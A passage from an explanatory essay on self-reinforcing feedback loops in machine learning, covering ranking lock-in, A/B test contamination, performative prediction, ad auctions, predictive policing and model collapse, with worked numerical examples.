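They expect the error to favour the old system, because it serves most of the traffic and so shapes most of the training data. In their first example, a redesign of the preview images in the recommendation feed had no significant effect in two tests, but later analyses found improvements after both launches. Changes to ranking goals also brought larger gains after launch than during testing.

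Zheng and Zhao give no effect sizes, and a comparison before and after a launch can pick up unrelated changes. Game creators may also have adapted their images to the new design, a change unrelated to training data. The examples show that test and launch results can differ, but not how much of the difference comes from shared clicks.

The two-item model isolates that part. A has a relevance of 0.10, B has 0.08, and users look at slot 2 half the time. Both rankers retrain after each round on the combined clicks from that round:

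| Starting order | Old ranker assumes | New ranker assumes | New ranker's share of searches | Result in the test | Result after a full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.5 (correct) | 0.3 | 10% | 7% fewer clicks, stable order | 3.6% fewer clicks, order changes every round |
| B above A | 0.5 (correct) | 0.8 | 10% | 7% fewer clicks for one round, then no difference | 7% fewer clicks for as long as A is stuck |
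| B above A | 0.8 | 0.5 (correct) | 50% | 8% more clicks for one round, then no difference | 8% more clicks for as long as A would have been stuck |

In the first row, the new ranker overestimates the position effect and puts B on top. Its searches make up only a tenth of the data, so most pages in the combined log still have A on top. From that log, it estimates 0.107 for A and 0.128 for B, so it puts B on top again. The shuffling begins only when the new ranker produces more than about 28% of the data, so a small test would show a loss of clicks but no sign that the order is unstable.

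In the second row, A is a new item that starts below B. The new ranker underestimates the position effect and, on its own, would leave A there indefinitely. But the old ranker moves A up in the other 90% of searches, and the clicks from those searches raise the new ranker's estimate for A to 0.096, compared with 0.053 for B. The new ranker then also places A above B. After a full launch, the old ranker no longer generates those clicks, so the next good item that starts low stays there. If the test begins after the old ranker has already placed A above B, it shows no harm at all.

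In the last row, a good correction loses its measured advantage because it also improves the old ranker. The new ranker moves A to the top in half of all searches, and the old ranker learns from those clicks and does the same. If the new ranker had moved A to the top in only 10% of searches, the old ranker would have kept B on top and the difference would have lasted.

Zheng and Zhao suggest training each ranker only on clicks from its own users and giving both rankers equal traffic. In the two-item model, this would reveal all three long-run results during the test. They acknowledge that this approach can be too expensive for a large system. Each ranker would also learn from fewer clicks, so its estimates would be noisier than after a full launch.

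They also propose increasing the new ranker's traffic in stages, including a period with an equal split, and tracking which items gain or lose exposure. A larger share of traffic lets popular content spread and gives creators a reason to adapt. But if the two rankers share training data, the old one can learn the new one's improvement during the equal split. A test at several traffic levels is therefore more informative if engineers also record how each ranker's order changes.

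### Limiting the harm from a wrong correction

The simplest safeguard is to limit how many people see the new ranking. If an overcorrecting ranker puts B above A in 10% of searches, clicks fall by 7% in those searches but by only 0.7% overall.

A ranker can also limit its own changes during training. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) penalizes a new ranker for giving items very different amounts of exposure from the old one. In simplified form, the ranker maximizes

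estimated clicks − penalty for the change in exposure

The penalty is strongest when clicks are scarce and weakens as the log grows. This suits errors due to chance, which also shrink with more data. An error in the position effect doesn't shrink, so with a large log the penalty can become too weak to help while the ranker is still wrong.

Another problem with a fixed penalty is that one large enough to prevent bad swaps can also block good ones and lock in the old order. When A is on top and the ranker uses a position effect of 0.3 for slot 2, it predicts that a swap will raise clicks per page from 0.14 to 0.163, but the swap actually lowers them to 0.13. A penalty would have to exceed 0.023 clicks to prevent this swap. If B were on top and the ranker used the correct position effect, moving A up would gain only 0.01 clicks, so the same penalty would block that improvement.

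Exploration reduces that risk, but engineers usually restrict it too. Celikik and colleagues describe a rule at Zalando that keeps the ranker's choices above a chosen position. Each place from that position down has a small fixed probability of being filled with a new item. Customers still see the strongest items first, but the rule produces no clicks on new items at the very top, where the Baidu study found the steepest drop in attention.

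A live test can also check the correction directly. In the example with an assumption of 0.3, the new ranker predicts a click-through rate of 13.3% for B in slot 1, but B gets 8%. Engineers can detect the error after one round by comparing the prediction with the result. They can also measure the true effect, because A gets 10% in slot 1 under the old ranker and 5% in slot 2 under the new one. This requires recording which ranker produced each page and assigning searches to the rankers at random.

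## What this shows about learning from self-generated feedback

Rankers are among the many models whose predictions change the data that later versions learn from. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and works out when repeated retraining converges.

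### When retraining settles

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that the other model would itself produce. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity < strong convexity ÷ smoothness

- Sensitivity is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
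- Strong convexity measures how steeply the training error (the *loss*) rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If it is high, the data pin the parameters down firmly.
- Smoothness, despite its name, is a number that should be small. It limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Deploying and retraining two models multiplies the distance between them by at most sensitivity × smoothness ÷ strong convexity. When this bound is below 1, every round brings the models closer, so retraining converges to the same model from any starting point.

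Suppose 5% of a bank's customers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate (the figures are invented). The bank predicts 5% and observes 7.5%. It retrains, predicts 7.5% and observes 8.75%. The predictions approach 10%, with the remaining distance halving each time. With squared error as the loss, strong convexity equals smoothness, so the sensitivity, meaning how much the default rate rises per point of predicted risk, has to be below 1 for the predictions to converge. Here it is 0.5. If it were 1.2, the predictions would climb until the bank expected everyone to default.

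The stable prediction of 10% is accurate, but it isn't the best one. If the bank predicted no risk, only 5% of its customers would default, and its average squared error would be 0.05 instead of 0.09. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together if the sensitivity is low relative to the strong convexity. For higher sensitivities, between half the limit and the limit itself, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining reliably converges to the model with the highest possible error.

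*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) says that convergence to a stable point has been a main focus of this research. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three conditions fails. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that above the same limit, adjusting the model gradually can also fail, whatever step sizes are used.

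### Why sorting breaks the guarantee

In the two-item model of lock-in and shuffling, the parameters are the two relevance estimates and the data are the clicks. Suppose the estimates are 0.0801 for A and 0.0800 for B, so A is in slot 1 and gets a click in 10% of searches. If A's estimate falls to 0.0799, B takes slot 1 and A's click-through rate drops to 5%. The change in the rate is 250 times the change in the estimate. A closer tie would make this ratio larger, so the sensitivity has no finite bound. The theorem therefore does not apply when the system sorts items by estimated relevance, even if the loss is well behaved.

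Retraining can still settle when the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. In the theorem's terms, lock-in means two models are stable, one for each order, and shuffling means none is. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example with no stable model. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

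A performatively optimal model, in the sense of lowest prediction error, could be the one with the worse ranking. When B is locked in above A, the system predicts both click-through rates correctly, and its average squared error per page is 0.121. With A on top and equally accurate predictions of the click-through rates, the error would be 0.128, because clicks in this range are harder to predict when they are more frequent. Lower prediction error therefore doesn't guarantee more clicks, so engineers who want more clicks have to measure them directly.

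Random variation in the order can restore a finite sensitivity. Suppose the system uses Boltzmann exploration and puts A in slot 1 with probability

σ((A's estimate − B's estimate) ÷ *T*)

where a higher *T* means more randomness. A small change in the estimates now changes A's share of slot 1 only slightly. With relevances of 0.10 and 0.08, users who look at slot 2 half the time, and retraining on the latest round, A's share of slot 1 develops as follows:

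| *T* | System assumes 0.8 (underestimated effect) | System assumes 0.3 (overestimated effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Settles at 2% or almost 100%, depending on the start | Swings between almost 0% and almost 100% |
| 0.01 | Settles at 99% | Swings between 3% and almost 100% |
| 0.05 | Settles at 62% | Settles at 58% |

In this example, moderate randomness ends the lock-in with little loss. Ending the swings takes so much randomness that A loses most of its advantage. At that setting, even a system with the correct position effect would put A on top in only 60% of searches. Stability alone is therefore a poor goal for a system that overcorrects.

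### Feedback in Bing's ad auctions

Advertisers add another feedback loop because they change their bids when their costs or clicks change. A/B tests have trouble measuring this because, as Bottou and colleagues point out, one auction involves several advertisers, so engineers can't easily split advertisers into separate groups as they split users. The researchers instead use *quasi-static analysis*, a method from physics. They assume that the engine changes a setting so slowly that bids always have time to adjust, and they estimate how a tiny change would affect where the bids settle.

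The method first needs to know what a click is worth to each advertiser. An advertiser that has chosen its bid well gains nothing from raising it slightly, so at that bid

value of a click = extra cost from a slightly higher bid ÷ extra clicks from a slightly higher bid

If raising a bid by one cent would bring two more clicks and cost $3 more, a click is worth $1.50 to that advertiser. The engine can't experiment with the bids, because advertisers expect to pay prices based on the bids they entered. But it ranks ads by bid times estimated click probability, so multiplying either number by 1.05 has the same effect on the ranking. The engine can therefore multiply its click estimates by small random amounts and charge prices based on the changed estimates. From the resulting clicks, it can work out what would have happened if the advertiser had changed its bid.

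The next step is to calculate how each advertiser would change its bid in response to a new setting, given that the bids of the others also move. The full effect on clicks is then

direct effect of the setting + sum over advertisers of (change in bid × effect of that bid on clicks)

Random variation also makes this calculation possible. Without it, a small change in a bid usually has no effect but occasionally flips the order, so the rates of change in the formula are either zero or undefined.

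Bottou and colleagues used the same kind of variation to tune γ, the power that reduces the weight of click estimates in the ranking. They varied the power and the minimum score at random over four weeks and 12 million result pages, which let them compare settings using real clicks. Simulating users with a click model would have taken fewer resources, but it might have repeated the click-model errors that the power is supposed to compensate for.

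The equilibrium method covers only advertisers whose ads appear often enough to measure. It can't predict which new advertisers might start bidding, and it fails when an advertiser can't find a profitable bid. Bottou and colleagues write that the programme "has not yet been fully realized".

Measuring the effect of tiny changes to a position estimate can miss lock-in. When B is locked in above A and the system assumes 0.8 for slot 2, lowering that estimate to 0.79 or even 0.7 doesn't change the ranking, because A moves up only when the estimate falls below 0.625. An engineer who tested only tiny changes would find no effect and might conclude that the position estimate didn't matter.

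### Patrols that generate crime records

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of two areas. Every day, the department draws a ball at random, sends its only officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball for the same area.

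If a visit is equally likely to uncover a crime in either area, the officer's long-run division of time depends on early luck. When the urn starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split is equally likely. If the chances are 10% and 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, although the intended division, in proportion to crime, would give it 52%.

This runaway result resembles lock-in, except that the area with more crime always ends up with all the patrols. Always putting the better item first would be right in a ranking, but sending every patrol to one area is a mistake when crime rates differ only slightly.

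Residents' crime reports offer some protection because they don't depend on where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula that gives the second area 54% of the patrols if reported and discovered crimes have equal weight. The error grows when the areas differ more. The researchers conclude that reports can weaken the feedback but can't remove it.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the discovered crimes. If one of two areas receives 90% of the patrols, the department ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With two areas, this has the same effect on the balance of the records as dividing each area's count by its share of patrols. Ensign and colleagues trace the idea to a survey method from 1952, which also underlies inverse propensity weighting.

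The correction was tested in simulations using data on drug crime in Oakland. One test divided patrols between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Estimated drug use implied that the top area should get 56.7% of them. In the urn simulation, that area ended up with all the patrols without the correction, and its share settled near 56.7% with it. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system, the results varied widely without the correction and scattered around 56.7% with it. These simulations show that the software could produce the loop, but they don't measure what happened in any city.

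The correction is easier in policing than in ranking because the department knows how often it sent officers to each area. A ranking system records where it put an item but has to estimate how many users looked there. The department has a similar problem if officers miss more crimes in one area than in another. Ensign and colleagues assume that discovered and reported crimes both follow the true crime rates, and warn that their solution may fail if that assumption is wrong.

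Errors in the correction also matter less in the urn. Suppose the department divides each record by the patrol share raised to a power, where a power of 1 gives the right correction. The second area gets 55% of the patrols with a power of 0.5, which corrects too little, and 51% with a power of 2, which corrects too much. The patrols neither lock in nor keep switching, because the department divides them in proportion to its records. If it sent every patrol to the area with the higher estimate, small errors could again determine where all the patrols go.

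### Generative models trained on their own output

Text and image generators can also train on their own output, since the web now contains a great deal of machine-made material. *Model collapse* is a decline in quality that occurs when each generation of a model trains on the output of the one before. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues showed it in experiments with language models and other generators. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

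Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that such experiments usually threw away the old data at each step. In practice, they argue, new material joins the old. They compared the two arrangements in a simple linear model. If *c* is the error of the first model, which learns only from real data, the error of generation *n* is

- when new data replace the old: *c* × *n*
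- when new data join the old: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

After ten generations, the error is 10*c* if each generation's data replaces the earlier data and 1.55*c* if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65*c*, however many generations follow. Each generation adds fresh random noise, but generation *n* supplies only 1/*n* of the accumulated data, so its noise contributes only 1/*n*² as much to the squared error.

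Accumulating data keeps the error bounded, but the synthetic batches add no new information, so the error stays higher than it would with real data. In the same linear model, ten batches of real data would have reduced the error to 0.1*c*.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. Each new model got worse when the previous model's output replaced the stories, but not when it was added to them. Using more synthetic stories without the originals only slowed the decline. A model that generates molecular structures behaved similarly. With pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when the originals stayed in the data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

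Keeping the original data may not be enough in every setting. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists despite a mixture of real and synthetic data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean an error that grows without limit, but they list other uses, including a loss of variety.

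The remedy only partly carries over to ranking, because old clicks already contain the effect of an earlier ranking, whereas original text is an example of what a language model should produce. Keeping all past clicks did not prevent lock-in in the two-item model. Collapse in the linear model comes from random noise, which larger batches would reduce, but lock-in comes from a wrong assumption about attention, and larger batches make lock-in harder to escape.

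### Recommenders that use language models

Some recommenders now combine user clicks with output from a language model. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated the resulting feedback loop with three such systems. One used a language model to invent extra interactions for new items, another to write profiles of users and items, and the third to choose the recommendations directly. The data covered films, books and local businesses.

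The simulation ran for five periods. In each one, a system recommended to each user as many items as that user had actually consumed in that period. The simulation recorded all the recommended items as consumed, and the system then retrained on the enlarged history.

The language models introduced errors that a ranker restricted to its own catalogue could not make. For the film data, 93% of the occupations in the generated profiles didn't match the users' records, and many profiles described the user as a "film critic", an occupation that the data set doesn't contain. The system that recommended items directly also invented between 4% (for films) and 13% (for local businesses) of the titles it recommended. The other two systems favoured popular items more than real users did.

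Park and colleagues then replaced half of the recommended items in the history with items that users had really chosen. For the system that recommended films directly, they compared recall, the share of a user's real choices that the system recommends, in the first and last periods:

| Source of new interactions | Change in recall | Users for whom an earlier recommendation got the most attention from the model |
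|---|---|---|
| Recommendations only | Down by up to 6% | 86–92% |
| Half recommendations, half real choices | Up 24% | 45–65% |

The real choices helped even though the system had no labels showing which half was real. But they also added newer information about users' tastes, so the improvement doesn't isolate the benefit of weakening the loop. The figures in the last column would probably fall anyway when the history contains fewer earlier recommendations.

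Park and colleagues describe the version without real choices as a stress test, not a realistic deployment. Its users accept everything, so position has no effect and even bad recommendations always get clicked. In a live product, users could ignore bad recommendations, which would correct some of the errors. The result supports using outside data, but it provides little evidence of how quickly a real recommender would decline.

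### When a system needs to know its own influence

A natural conclusion would be that any system learning from its own feedback must know how it affects that feedback. This is too strong. Suppose a ranker shows A and B in random order, so that each spends half its time in each slot. Any assumption about slot 2 then changes both estimates by the same factor:

| Assumed examination of slot 2 (true value 0.5) | A's estimate | B's estimate | A's lead |
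|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.081 | 0.065 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 0.133 | 0.107 | 25% |

The order is right in every row, but an ad engine would also need the correct level to decide which ads meet its minimum score. With the estimates in the last row, some ads would qualify that should not.

Using only clicks from randomly ordered searches would waste most of the data. If a site randomizes 1% of its searches and ranks items from those clicks alone, its estimates have ten times the standard error they would have if all searches were random. The site would make better use of its data by measuring the position effect in the random searches and then correcting the clicks from the other 99%. That correction requires a correct model of how the ranker influences clicks.

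Outside data can make such a model unnecessary if they measure the right thing. Real text does this for a language model. Experts' relevance ratings do it less well for a search engine, as the Baidu results suggest. If police officers overlook more crime in one area and residents there also report less of it, neither random patrols nor residents' reports would accurately compare crime between areas. The department would need an independent measure, such as a survey of victims.

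Deliberate variation also reveals only the effects that appear during the experiment. Swapping two ads for a single search shows how position changes clicks on that page, but not whether months of seeing an item change a user's tastes, as in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, or how advertisers will revise their bids. To measure the effect on tastes, engineers would have to show the same users a different ranking for months.
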